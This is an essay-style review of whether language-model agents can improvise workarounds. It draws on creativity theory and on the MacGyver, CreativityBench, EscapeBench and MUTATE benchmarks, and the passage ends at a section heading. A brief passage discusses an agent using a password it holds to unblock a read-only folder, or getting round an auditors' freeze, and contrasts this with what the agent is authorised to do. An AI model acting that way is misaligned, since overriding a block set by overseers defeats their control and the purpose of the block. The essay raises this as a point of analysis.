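# Can language-model agents improvise workarounds that no documentation anticipated?

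## What counts as an improvised workaround

A workaround is a way of reaching a goal after the usual way has failed. Nurses whose patients' wristbands will not scan stick spare barcodes on a cart or a doorjamb, and a clerk whose software has no field for a card payment types it into a field meant for statistics. Both cases appear in *Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014), which draws on a survey of some 300 articles on working life to build a general account of the practice. Alter thought such an account might help answer when software could design and perform workarounds on its own. That was a remote prospect in 2014, but it is now a practical matter because companies give computer work to agents, which are language models that repeatedly read the state of an environment, choose an action and see the result. Whether a blocked agent can find a way round that nobody wrote down for it depends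 a good deal on what "way round" and "nobody wrote down" mean, and people use both phrases loosely.

### The agent and the blocked path

The language model inside an agent only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, shows the model the task and a description of the available tools. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the permitted steps run out. The agent can affect the world only through those tools, so an agent without a mail tool cannot send mail.

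Suppose an agent has to produce a monthly sales report for an accountant. Its instructions are to run a script that saves the report in a shared folder, where the accountant will open it the next morning. This month the folder has become read-only, so programs can open the files in it but cannot add any. The agent runs the script, and the harness returns an error message. The model then has to choose its next action with that message as its only new information.

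The instruction to run the script is a procedure, a sequence of steps set by someone or by habit for reaching a goal. A workaround is a course of action that reaches the original goal after the procedure has failed or someone has ruled it out. According to Alter, a workaround requires an existing process, a goal, an obstacle, and the ability to imagine and carry out an alternative. He excludes accidents and mistakes, since they aren't attempts to get around the obstacle. If a typing error had sent the report to a different folder and the accountant had happened to find it there, the report would have arrived without a workaround. An agent that runs the script ten times until the folder recovers hasn't used a workaround either.

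Which workarounds count as success depends on how the goal is stated. If the goal is "a file in this folder", the only way to achieve it is to make the folder writable again, but if it is "the accountant can open the report tomorrow", there are many ways. People tend to write the first kind of goal in their instructions when they mean the second, so anyone who builds a test has to choose between them before judging whether an agent succeeded.

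Many workarounds are documented. Service desks that follow the IT Infrastructure Library, a widely used set of guidelines for running computer services, record theirs in a Known Error Database. An agent that looks up "shared folder read-only" there and finds "use the backup folder" is following a second documented procedure rather than improvising. The boundary between improvised and documented workarounds also shifts over time. *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms*, a study of how organisations change from below, describes employees' deviations that spread to co-workers and became official practice.

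A workaround is improvised when the agent puts it together during the task, from what it has at hand, without its instructions having supplied it. This is close to the older usage that Alter reports, in which improvisation means that design and execution overlap. The agent's loop allows that overlap because the agent can try something, read the new error and revise. Some well-known tests require only that a model write a complete plan in one reply, which means it designs a workaround without executing it.

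### New to whom?

Most psychologists define creativity as a combination of novelty and usefulness. Runco and Jaeger gave the usual overview of this "standard definition" in 2012. The usefulness requirement excludes things that are merely odd. Kant observed that there can be original nonsense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) recalls. If an agent responded to the read-only folder by renaming the report with a random string of letters, its response would be original but useless.

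Philosophers have challenged the usefulness requirement for creativity. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly to torture them. They argue that it may be creative even though it fails at its own purpose. Paisley Livingston keeps a weaker requirement, that the product be an effective means to its intended end, whether or not that end is good. Livingston's version seems right for workarounds. We can judge a workaround's effectiveness by whether it achieves the blocked goal, and ask separately whether the agent should have used it.

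Novelty gives more trouble, because an action can be new in at least four senses:

- It may be absent from the instructions given: the prompt, the manual, the descriptions of the tools.
- It may be absent from the training data, the mass of text from which the model learned.
- It may be new to the agent.
- It may be new to the world.

The last two come from the philosopher Margaret Boden, who calls them psychological and historical creativity in *Creativity in a Nutshell*. A psychologically creative idea is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, no matter how many people had it before. A historically creative one has, as far as anyone knows, occurred to nobody else. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl is still creative even though Shakespeare had the idea first. But Boden adds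 that she deserves less credit if an adult had been talking around the subject with her and had mentioned one or more of the key ideas. A prompt that lists the useful objects, or hints that the usual tool is broken, reduces an agent's credit in much the same way.

"New to the agent" is hard to apply to a language model. A person usually remembers having had an idea, but an agent whose harness keeps no notes between sessions could find the same workaround every month, and it would be new to that run each time. Checking the training data does not settle whether an idea is new to the model, because a model may have met a sentence once in training, retained nothing usable from it, and later reached the same idea by combining other things it did retain. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, locates originality in an idea's causal history. By her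 test, Newton's calculus was original, although Leibniz also had one, because Newton did not copy it. Applying this test to a model requires knowing whether it reproduced a text or worked the answer out, which is rarely clear from the answer alone.

The sales report shows how a workaround can fit one sense of the term but not another. Suppose the office print server keeps a copy of every job for thirty days, and staff can retrieve the copies. The agent could leave the report there or simply mail it.

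| What the agent does | Absent from its instructions? | Absent from training data? | New to the agent? | New to the world? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mails the report to the accountant | Yes | No | Hardly | No |
| Leaves it on the print server, as a clerk once did without telling anyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the same after reading of the trick in the office manual | No | Yes | No | No |
| Does the same from notes it kept last month | Yes | Yes | No | No |

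If no clerk had ever thought of the workaround, every entry in the second row would be "yes". An idea that is new to the world is also new in the other senses, because nobody can have written down an idea that nobody has had. Being new in any of the other senses doesn't make an idea new to the world.

The table doesn't show that whether a trick is "in the training data" depends on how general a description counts as the same trick. No public text describes this particular server, but somebody on the web has surely suggested storing a file temporarily in a print queue. Test designers can read their own documentation to confirm that it doesn't mention a workaround. Confirming that the training data doesn't contain it is far harder, because developers seldom publish what they trained on and researchers have only partial methods for finding out.

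### How far the action departs from the procedure

Workarounds also differ in how much of the procedure the agent has to give up. This is easier to describe in terms of an action's mechanism, the physical, logical or procedural principle by which it produces its result.

The smallest departure is substitution, in which the agent replaces a missing tool with another that works by the same mechanism. For example, it saves the report in the backup folder, which still involves writing a file to disk. Recombination goes further by joining familiar steps in a way that no instruction describes. One page of the documentation might explain how to write to a temporary folder, and another how to add a folder to the list that the accountant's program searches. The agent does one and then the other, and the report appears on the accountant's screen. In a mechanism shift, the agent reaches the same goal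 by a different principle. For example, it mails the report or leaves it on the print server instead of storing it on the shared disk.

These degrees measure how far a workaround departs from the procedure, which is a poor guide to how novel it is. Mailing the file is a mechanism shift, but it is an old and familiar office workaround. Conversely, people find some substitutions inventive. *MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), a collection of household problems for language models, includes one whose solution uses a wine bottle as a rolling pin. This is a substitution because both flatten dough by rolling a cylinder over it. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) includes another unlikely substitution, using the hard, sharp tip of a key in place of a knife to open a sealed box.

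Most such cases are what Boden calls exploration. She compares it to leaving the motorway for a small road, where the driver may be surprised by the village at the end but the road was already on the map. She keeps the word transformation for a change to the map itself, which makes it possible to think of things the old style of thought ruled out. Mailing the report is exploration, and so is probably nearly everything an office agent will ever need to do.

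The boundary between substitution and mechanism shift is not sharp. Suppose the agent saves to a network drive. The script issues the same command as before, which suggests substitution, but the data now travel down a cable to another machine, which suggests a mechanism shift. Anyone classifying solutions has to decide how detailed the descriptions will be before looking at the results, because any substitution becomes a mechanism shift when described in enough detail.

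### Seeing the option and choosing it

An agent has to notice that a print server can store data before it can use the server that way. Psychologists and designers call such a possibility an affordance, meaning an action that an object's properties make possible, whether or not anyone made the object for it. For example, a key can be used for prying, and a server that keeps copies can be used for storage.

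People often overlook possible uses of familiar things. The classic demonstration is the candle problem, which the psychologist Karl Duncker published in a German book in 1935 (English translation 1945). Participants get a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and have to fix the candle to a wall. In later versions, no wax may drip on the surface below. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. Many people fail or take a long time, and they do better when the box comes empty, with the tacks beside it. According to *Expectation Violation in Political Decision Making*, Duncker's explanation was that people fixate on an object's usual function, so they see a box full of tacks as a container and not as a shelf. This is called functional fixedness, and it varies with the object. *How can I use it?*, an article on memory and the uses of objects, contrasts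 string, which can be used in many ways, with a traffic light, which cannot.

A tool description that reads "prints documents" might affect an agent the way the tacks in the box affected Duncker's participants, by drawing attention to one function and away from the others. This is a guess. Duncker's participants had handled boxes for years, whereas a language model has read about them, including in many discussions of the candle problem, so fixedness in models needs to be measured separately.

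To improvise a workaround, an agent has to think of many different options and then narrow them to one that works. The psychologist J. P. Guilford called these divergent and convergent thinking, and Tian and colleagues built their problems to require both. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a similar sequence in people, who generate ideas from memory and then examine them for novelty and effectiveness. With the sales report, the divergent part is listing the options: backup folder, temporary folder, mail, print server, changing the folder's permissions, asking someone. The convergent part requires facts about this office. For example, some operating systems switch a whole disk to read-only when they detect errors on it, and if that has happened here, saving the file to any other folder on the same disk will also fail. An agent can fail at either part: it may never think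 of the print server, or it may produce a dozen ideas and pick one that cannot work.

### When a new action is worth taking

An action can be an improvised workaround without being a good one. To be good, it seems that an action must reach the goal, be feasible with the agent's tools and access, fall within what the agent is authorised and meant to do, and have acceptable side effects and resource use.

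Tests have mostly focused on the first two. Tian and colleagues asked human graders whether a proposed solution was feasible and efficient, feasible but inefficient, or infeasible; one infeasible proposal was to lift an egg yolk with chopsticks. The efficiency grade counts wasted effort but no other downside. In a preliminary experiment, Qian and colleagues scored answers on correctness, feasibility, physical grounding, coverage of the stated constraints, proper use of the available tools, and creativity. Those criteria are probably enough for one of the experiment's problems, getting debris off the bottom of a deep pool with only a short skimmer and a few other objects. In an office, where an agent handles other people's data and is subject to their rules, the criteria leave out the questions where a mistake is most likely to cause harm.

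In one of Alter's examples, an ordering system in several nursing homes blocked excessive doses of medication. Staff got round the block by entering several smaller doses of the same drug that added up to the full amount, although they could have spoken to the pharmacist or the physician. This solved their immediate problem of getting the order into the system, but the block was there to stop that order. In another of his cases, call-centre workers typed dummy data into compulsory fields to reach an insurance quote faster, which caused problems for whoever later relied on the customer records.

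"Authorised" and "meant" are separate terms because an action can fit one and not the other. An agent may hold a password that lets it make the shared folder writable again, but being able to do this doesn't mean it has permission. Conversely, one definition that Alter quotes, from Campbell's (2012) work on bureaucracies, describes a workaround as a response that breaks a rule while serving the rule's intent. Whether an action counts as a workaround therefore can't be decided from the agent's access or the rule's wording alone.

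Whether a workaround is appropriate usually depends on why the path is blocked. If the disk is failing, anyone would want the report saved elsewhere. If auditors have frozen the month's figures, a new report may defeat the purpose of the freeze wherever the agent saves it, so the agent should stop and ask. The error message could be the same in both cases. Alter observes that workarounds are more likely to cause new problems when the people who devise them do not understand the reason for the existing routine, and an agent that has read only one line of error text does not understand it either. Side effects are easier to list but no easier to weigh. Emailing the report leaves sales figures in an archive, and a copy on the print server may be open to the whole office.

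### How tests turn this into a score

The commonest figure in the literature is pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed. Researchers often run each task several times to steady the estimate. With *n* tasks, *k* runs of each, and *c*ᵢ successes on task *i*, the estimate is

pass@1 = (1/*n*) Σ *c*ᵢ/*k*.

This differs from counting a task as solved if any of the *k* runs succeeds. An agent with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt has a pass@1 of 30%, but its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. For workarounds, pass@1 is usually the relevant figure because a real office is not reset after a failed attempt. Pass@1 also records only outcomes, so an agent that mailed the report and an agent that overrode the auditors' freeze would both count as successes unless the test checks for the difference.

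A program can check a file with known contents, but it can't check a paragraph about a wine bottle, because there is no complete list of acceptable answers. Many researchers therefore use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. In their preliminary experiment, Qian and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade answers by GPT-4.1-mini from 1 to 5 on each of their six criteria. Model judges are cheap and quick, but they read descriptions of actions without seeing the actions, so they may accept a fluent account of something physically impossible. They can also assess novelty only by comparing an answer with what they learned in training. A more structured prompt raised the average feasibility score in that experiment from 3.44 to 3.52 over 100 tasks, a gap small enough that the judge's own inconsistency might well have produced it. Qian and colleagues say that reliance on model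 judges makes creativity hard to measure rigorously.

Human graders are imperfect too. Tian and colleagues had three people examine every problem in their collection and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.67 on whether a problem was solvable and 0.77 on whether solving it efficiently required using an object unconventionally.

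## Household objects put to unintended uses

Tian and colleagues needed human checkers because a language model, GPT-4, had written their problems. It wrote each one in three rounds. The first set a plain task with a few objects, the second gave an object a property that ruled out the easy solution, and the third added unnecessary objects. GPT-4 also attempted 200 of the problems after each round. Its rate of feasible and efficient solutions fell from 39.1% after the first round to 25.4% after the last, so the extra rounds made the problems harder, at least for GPT-4.

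The finished collection has 1,683 problems. The checkers judged that 377 had no solution with the objects listed, and that 1,073 of the other 1,306 required using at least one object for something other than its normal purpose. Keeping the unsolvable problems was a good decision, because without them a solver would never be penalized for always proposing a solution.

### People and the models of 2023

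Seven models and 252 people in the UK worked on a sample of 323 problems using only words, and paid graders marked their answers. Graders counted an answer as correct if it gave a feasible solution, efficient or not, or soundly explained why the problem had no solution. A randomly chosen person's answer was correct 65.1% of the time, compared with 62.4% for GPT-4, 52.7% for Claude 2, and between 35.5% and 42.0% for the other five models. All seven models are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

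People scored slightly higher than GPT-4 overall, but GPT-4 gave more feasible solutions, which made up 60.3% of its answers and 55.2% of people's. People came out ahead because they correctly explained that a problem was impossible in 9.9% of their answers, against 2.1% for GPT-4. So a 2023 model was already slightly better than a random member of the panel at describing a workable improvisation, but much worse at reporting that none existed. This matters for agents because some obstacles have no workaround.

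People tended to solve a problem completely or not at all, and they misjudged whether it had a solution more often than GPT-4 did (18.6% of answers against 10.8%). Tian and colleagues suspect that the participants lacked specialist knowledge. For example, when asked to rid flowers of aphids with items that included garlic and a spray bottle, GPT-4 proposed soaking crushed garlic, while one participant replied that they did not know how to repel aphids. People did better with familiar things. To heat leftover pizza in a hotel room, they suggested wrapping it in foil and ironing it, whereas GPT-4 suggested boiling a kettle and trying to use the steam.

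Tian and colleagues manually checked 200 of GPT-4's infeasible solutions to see what was wrong with them. The most common error, at 42.4%, was using a tool in a way its physical properties do not allow, such as stapling duct tape onto broken glasses. Another 10.8% were spatial mistakes, such as putting a shoe box inside a DVD case. About a quarter of the solutions used objects that weren't on the list or ignored a stated restriction. In 17.7%, the plan did not achieve the goal, as when GPT-4 suggested cutting up a comforter so that it would take up less room in a suitcase.

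Different prompts reduced these errors somewhat. Prompting GPT-4 to check each step and revise reduced infeasible solutions by 9.7 percentage points. Prompting it to list what each object could do before planning reduced them by only 4.3 points, but raised the share of efficient solutions by 6.5 points. The listing prompt also helped Claude 2 and Llama 2, but the checking prompt did not. With the checking prompt, Llama 2 labeled its first answer wrong every time and then changed it blindly.

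### From an object to what it can do

A person has to read every answer to a MacGyver problem, which is slow and expensive. Qian and colleagues wanted tasks that a program could mark, so they built CreativityBench on a knowledge base that records what household objects can do and why. Each entry links an object to its parts, each part to its attributes, and those attributes to affordances, the uses they make possible. For example, a key's tip is thin, hard and sharp, so it can cut or pry.

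Attributes describe either a part's physical properties, such as material and rigidity, or its state, such as whether it is wet, hot, full or within reach. State can change what an object is good for. For example, an empty vacuum-cleaner bag can store things, while a full one can serve as a cushion.

Qian and colleagues write each affordance as *f* = (*a*, *C*ᵤ, *C*ₑ, *C*ᵣ), an action and three conditions. The conditions cover what someone must first do to the object, what the surroundings must provide, and what the thing acted upon must be like. For example, to cut with a spectacle lens, one has to break it first, and the material being cut has to be softer than glass. Every part has one intended use, at level 0, and five unintended ones, from level 1, which hardly anyone would try, to level 5, which comes naturally.

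GPT-5.2 wrote the entries, which cover 3,816 objects, 26,238 parts and 157,427 affordances in eight settings, such as a kitchen and a garage. The knowledge base describes at most about 400 kinds of object, because Qian and colleagues sampled 50 objects per setting and then generated up to 48 variants of each, with different materials and states.

### Building a task backwards

Each task has a story, a set of objects and a stored answer, which names an object, a part and an affordance. Qian and colleagues started with the answer and had GPT-5.2 write a story in which that answer would be the best choice. The example of the key and the sealed box is theirs, but the details below are invented to show the procedure.

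Suppose the program samples the tip of a key and the affordance of cutting thin material. GPT-5.2 writes a first-person problem that mentions neither the key nor cutting: "A parcel has arrived with its flaps taped down and my scissors are at the office. What can I use?" It then compares the tip with the key's other parts. If another part would do the job better, or nearly as well, the program discards this answer and samples again.

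The scene also contains 3, 6, 9 or 12 other objects as distractors. GPT-5.2 compares each of their parts with the key's tip for accessibility, side effects, safety, how common the use is and how willing people would be to try it. A kitchen knife would be rejected because it opens parcels better than a key does. A spoon might be kept as a similar but inferior option, and a pillow as a dissimilar one. The model under test receives the story and full descriptions of all the objects, and has to name an object and a part and explain how to use them. A program checks the two names for an exact match.

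The result is 14,280 tasks, spread roughly evenly over the six levels. About one in six is at level 0, where the stored answer is the part's ordinary function rather than an unintended use.

The key example also shows how fine the marking is. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with pictures, explains the same trick by the key's serrated edge instead of its tip. If the knowledge base lists edge and tip as separate parts, a solver could give one of the team's own explanations and lose the mark because the expected answer was the other.

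### Which models found the stored answer

Qian and colleagues tested ten models. The last column of the table is a model judge's rating, from 1 to 5, of the instructions that came with fully matching answers.

| Model | Right object | Right object and part | Quality of instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1% | 18.2% | 3.87 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 48.6% | 16.9% | 3.87 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 57.2% | 11.9% | 2.82 |
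| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.5% | 16.7% | 3.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.9% | 15.3% | 3.46 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 25.9% | 2.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 24.8% | 2.74 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% | 18.8% | 2.48 |
| Llama-3-70B | 55.3% | 21.5% | 2.72 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 52.6% | 20.9% | 2.66 |

On average, the models identified the right object in 51.5% of tasks and both the right object and the right part in 19.1%, a relative drop of 63%. Qian and colleagues take this as evidence that models identify which object might help without identifying what makes it useful. Some drop is unavoidable because naming a part is an additional choice. Objects have about seven parts on average, so guessing the part of a correctly chosen object would succeed about one time in seven. When the models had the right object, they named the right part more than one time in three, which is well above chance but still poor.

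A matching name doesn't prove that the model has the mechanism right either. The judge gave the fully matching answers an average of 3.59 for feasibility but only 3.20 for whether the instructions were based on the part's actual properties. The lowest average, 2.80, was for whether they considered the conditions the target object had to meet, such as whether the tape in the parcel example was thin enough to cut.

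Models handled common uses better than rare ones. Qian and colleagues measured how common a use was by the number of similar affordances in the knowledge base, and also by level. Models did worst when the stored use had few similar affordances, and they did worse at levels 1 and 2 than at levels 3 to 5. These results fit the idea that models mostly recall uses that people have often written about. But rare uses may also work less well physically, which would make the stored answer harder to defend.

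Larger models did better, but the gains shrank as size increased. Qwen3 improved from 18.8% with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 24.8% with 14 billion, and then only to 25.9% with 32 billion. Gains also shrank across GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.2, but OpenAI doesn't publish their sizes and they aren't all from the same release, so I rely on the Qwen figures here.

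Qian and colleagues then varied how the models ran, mostly on a tenth of the tasks. That sample wasn't entirely representative, since GPT-5.2 scored 14.2% on it under normal conditions. They first raised the temperature, which makes a model pick less likely words more often. This should have helped if the models' only problem was a lack of variety. GPT-5.2 improved slightly, but smaller models generally got worse, often because they named objects or parts that weren't in the scene.

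In the interactive mode, a model had to request object descriptions one at a time. Every score fell, with GPT-5.2 dropping from 14.2% to 8.3% and Qwen3-32B from 24.9% to 7.0%. Most models answered after only a few requests. GPT-5.2 had requested the right object's description in only 8.3% of the cases where it got both object and part wrong, and in only 29.8% of the cases where it got both right. Many of its correct answers must therefore have come from the object's name or the story. An agent that behaved this way in an office would choose tools by their names without reading the documentation.

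### Does a reasoning procedure help?

The pilot study mentioned earlier had already suggested that guiding a model through an analysis of its tools helps very little. Qian and colleagues took tasks from MacGyver and compared a plain prompt with a procedure that had the model list the tools, divide them into parts, infer each part's properties and uses, and check every step against the constraints. With the procedure, feasibility rose slightly and the score for physical grounding rose from 3.44 to 3.54. When the judge compared the two answers, it preferred the procedure's answer on physical grounding in 47% of cases and the plain one in 41%. The procedure did worse on creative reasoning, and Qian and colleagues suggest that a fixed structure may restrict divergent thinking.

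That explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. When Qian and colleagues repeated the pilot with pictures of the scenes, using the same model and judge, the procedure improved creativity. The listing prompt from 2023 is also a fixed structure, and human graders found that it produced more efficient solutions. On CreativityBench, a similar procedure barely changed GPT-5.2's score and raised the scores of Llama-3-70B and Ministral-3-14B by three to four percentage points. The procedure's effect seems small and dependent on the model.

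### Do reasoning and creative tool use come apart?

GPT-5.2 gives better instructions than Qwen3-32B but finds the stored answer less often (18.2% versus 25.9%), so Qian and colleagues argue that strong analytical reasoning does not bring creative tool use with it. With over 14,000 tasks, the gap isn't due to chance, but it might not reflect a difference in creativity.

GPT-5.2's wrong answers are the main reason for doubt. In 47.9% of tasks it chose a different object from the stored one, but the judge gave those proposals an average feasibility of 4.30, almost the same as the 4.39 for its fully matching answers. For Qwen3-32B the averages were 2.69 and 3.23. If the judge is roughly right, the benchmark has a serious problem as a test of improvisation, because it marked many workable GPT-5.2 answers wrong for differing from the answer key.

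The team's defence is that the checks during construction removed better alternatives, and that a single stored answer makes models easier to compare. They don't claim that nothing else could work. They also report that a judge preferred the stored answer to the model's wrong one in more than 95% of cases. However, the judge's prompt included the knowledge base's own case for the stored answer, and asked how convincing the model's proposal remained after reading it. I don't think a preference obtained in that way can settle whether the answer key is fair. (How far to trust model judges in general is a matter for a later section.)

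The instructions also don't match the marking. Models are instructed to find the best part to accomplish the task "creatively", but the stored answer was selected by a comparison that favours common, safe and convenient uses. A model that follows the word "creatively" might pick a more unusual part and lose the mark. Nobody has tested whether this happens.

The answer key also depends heavily on one model. GPT-5.2 generated the objects, their uses and the stories, and it rated which alternatives were worse. If it wrongly rates a material as too weak for a job, the error can pass through every stage. Even though GPT-5.2 produced the key, its own test answers differed from it in more than four tasks out of five. This may be because comparing two parts at a time is much easier than choosing among dozens, or because the key is partly arbitrary. People reviewed only 0.1% of the task outputs, of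 which 98% passed.

Ten people with scientific or technical backgrounds tried 100 of the tasks and found the stored answer 14.6% of the time, less often than Qwen3-4B. Qian and colleagues attribute this to the amount of reading, which is reasonable because a scene with twelve distractors lists some 1,400 attributes, about 108 per object. But then the test measures the ability to handle long lists as well as creativity, and differences in that ability could also contribute to the gap between GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B. When the same people reviewed the stored answers, they rated the case for them 3.58 out of 5, which is moderately favourable.

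The results show that matching GPT-5.2's stored choice and explaining a use well are different skills. To show that reasoning and creative tool use are also distinct abilities, researchers would need to measure each model's reasoning separately and give credit for any answer that works. I suspect much of GPT-5.2's deficit would disappear under such marking.

### What words leave out

CreativityBench gives the solver much of the solution by listing the objects' properties. Someone trying to open a taped parcel has to notice that a key is hard and thin, but the benchmark's solver is given those properties and only has to connect them with the goal. Making that connection is still part of improvising, but the descriptions largely remove the part that Duncker's participants found difficult, which was seeing a familiar box as something else.

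The follow-up by Qian and colleagues restores some of what the earlier work left out. It includes pictures for 333 tasks at three levels of detail, so a model sees the whole scene and can then ask for a closer view of an object or a part. The models were newer, but they scored no better. GPT-5.4 found the right object and part in 19.2% of tasks, and Qwen3-VL-32B, the best model not trained for the task, did so in 24.0%. With so few tasks, that gap could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 looked at 1.7 objects on average and Qwen3-VL-32B at 4.8. These figures are from the spring of 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

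In the text version, natural uses were easier than odd ones, and distractors similar to the stored answer raised scores. With pictures, natural uses were no easier, and similar distractors lowered scores. Qian and colleagues had suggested that similar objects draw attention to the relevant use. That may be true of descriptions, where the same words recur from object to object, but it evidently doesn't hold for tool use in general.

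Qian and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 868 separate tasks, first to imitate methodical searches and then to prefer sound steps over plausible but mistaken ones. Its score rose from 15.6% to 41.7%, and it needed about a third as many turns. None of the test objects appeared in the training tasks, so the model can't have memorised the answers. But the training and test answers come from the same knowledge base, so the model may have learned to inspect parts properly, or it may have learned what kind of answer GPT-5.2 tends to store there. Testing the trained model on MacGyver problems with human graders would help to tell which.

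The three examples described in detail give mixed evidence. In one, damp hair and soap block a sink's overflow slot. The untrained models suggested a razor blade or the cutting head of a beard trimmer, but the stored answer, the trimmer's plastic guard comb, is clearly better. In another, the task is to trim wrapping paper without a ruler, and the stiff lid of a storage bin is a better answer than the rubber grip of a pen. In the third, a metal hook presses into a painted wall. The untrained model suggested padding it with a towel, which was marked wrong because the stored answer is the rubber pad on the end of a shower-curtain rod. The pad may well stay in place better, but most people would probably use the towel, and it would probably work.

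Nobody tested either object on a wall. In both versions a program compares names, so the model never learns whether its idea worked and can't revise it. An agent trying to get around a read-only folder, by contrast, gets another error message if its workaround fails.

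## Escape rooms with several ways out

Escape-room games provide the feedback that the household problems lacked, because the player sees the result of each action. Qian, Han and colleagues (2024) turned such games into *EscapeBench*, a text-only test for agents. An agent can move between scenes, click on things to examine them or pick them up, apply a tool to an object, type a string into something like a lock, and combine two tools into a new one. Some of the required uses are odd. In one game, the player has to use soap to free a handbag's rusty zipper. When the researchers asked GPT-4o about the soap, it suggested making a surface slippery but didn't mention the zipper.

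Even a player who knew the whole solution would need about 108 actions, on average, to finish a game. An agent that makes no progress for 50 actions gets a hint, so it always finishes eventually, and the number of hints shows how much help it needed. Twelve models from 2024 completed about 15% of a game, on average, before their first hint. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 29%, while people completed 60%. Qian and colleagues published these results in conference proceedings in July 2025, and the models are now long out of date.

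All the models sometimes repeated an action that had just failed. The larger ones also abandoned promising leads. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro clicked once on a safe with a card slot and then walked away, although it had the right card in its bag.

To fix this, Qian and colleagues built EscapeAgent, a harness with two extra parts. Reflection keeps a list of unsolved tasks and the actions that have failed on each. Foresight prompts the model to suggest uses for its tools whenever it picks up a new one or discovers a task, and the agent then tries the plausible suggestions. EscapeAgent cut the hints GPT-4o needed from 10.3 to 5.0 per game. On normal-difficulty games, GPT-4o needed 9.8 hints without either part, 6.8 with Reflection, 7.2 with Foresight and 5.0 with both. Weaker models gained less, and Yi-1.5-34B still needed 22.6 hints per game, down from 24.0.

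EscapeBench has a serious drawback as a test of workarounds because each game has one prescribed solution. An agent that thinks of a different way to open a handbag, for example, makes no progress.

### Four routes to the same goal

*Beyond One Path* (Park, Baek and colleagues, May 2026) introduces MUTATE, a benchmark of ten new scenarios written for the existing EscapeBench game engine, each with several solutions. Six scenarios have a single phase, and four have two phases separated by a checkpoint. The team planned four routes through each phase, each working by a different mechanism. One uses a tool's physical properties directly, one relies on a different physical or chemical principle, and two are what the team calls creative leaps, such as getting information from a clue or changing the surroundings.

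In the beehive scenario, the agent has to get rid of a beehive. It can do this in four ways:

- put on protective clothing and take the nest down;
- calm the bees with smoke from burning newspaper;
- restore the phone number on a damaged flyer and call in experts;
- use a floral lure to draw the swarm to a tree in the garden.

The agent gets four attempts, and each route closes once the agent has used it. Suppose that on the first attempt it puts on the clothing and removes the nest. The second attempt restarts the scenario, but the prompt now contains a list of forbidden finishing actions, which includes removing the nest, and an instruction to find a different solution. If the agent then smokes the bees out, that action joins the list too. An attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of steps or spends 20 steps in a row on pointless repetition. Each attempt can find at most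 one route, so an agent can find all four only if every attempt succeeds.

This kind of block is easier to deal with than the read-only folder, because the agent learns from the prompt that other solutions may exist and which ones are closed. An office agent gets only an error message, and there may be no other path. MUTATE has no unsolvable problems like those in MacGyver, so it can't show whether an agent knows when to stop looking.

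Every model in the team's detailed results found the protective clothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also found the smoke and the lure, and missed only the phone call. Qwen3-235B also found the phone call, but not the smoke or the lure. GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick found only the clothing in four attempts.

### Grading the attempts that fail

Counting routes leaves out failed attempts, even inventive ones such as improvising a cover for the hive that doesn't hold the bees. Park and colleagues therefore added a second measure, which scores each attempt to apply a tool, craft one or type something in, unless it succeeded at once. A model judge reads the attempt and the short "thought" the agent wrote before it, then gives three marks. Originality is how far the action departs from the conventional use of the object. Elaboration is how much detail the thought gives about the mechanism. Groundedness is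 how well the thought justifies the action. Elaboration and groundedness therefore depend mainly on what the agent wrote about its action, which matters when comparing harnesses.

| Solver | Routes found | Originality | Elaboration | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 2.76 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.2% | 2.65 | 2.83 | 3.59 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.6% | 2.53 | 3.34 | 3.32 |
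| Qwen3-235B | 39.3% | 2.76 | 3.12 | 3.39 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23.2% | 2.26 | 2.67 | 3.13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 16.1% | 2.46 | 2.70 | 3.45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 12.5% | 2.60 | 2.80 | 3.15 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.5% | 2.28 | 2.47 | 2.92 |
| People | 79.9% | – | – | – |

(The percentages are out of 56 routes, but one phase has only three, so the most anyone could find is 55.)

The people were four graduate students from the team's laboratory and neighbouring groups, and each spent six or seven hours on the ten scenarios. They saw the same information on screen as the agents, but they could remember it. By the second attempt, a student knew where the lighter was and what was written on the flyer. An agent started every attempt afresh and could see only its last ten steps. Claude's attempts took 27 steps on average, so by the end it could usually no longer see what it had found at the beginning. Memory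 surely explains some of the gap between 54% and 80%.

A gap of this kind can appear even when the task requires no improvisation. *AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses escape rooms in which each puzzle has a single computed answer, and the challenge is to carry results through a long chain of tools and clues. On the longest chains, with 25 elements, people solved 80.0% of the puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 60.0% and GPT-5.4 solved 43.3%. Guo and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to losing track of the state of the room, departing from the clues and not passing results along. An agent playing MUTATE can fail to complete an escape route for any of these reasons, even when it has a good idea of how to escape.

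### Do better ideas lead to more routes?

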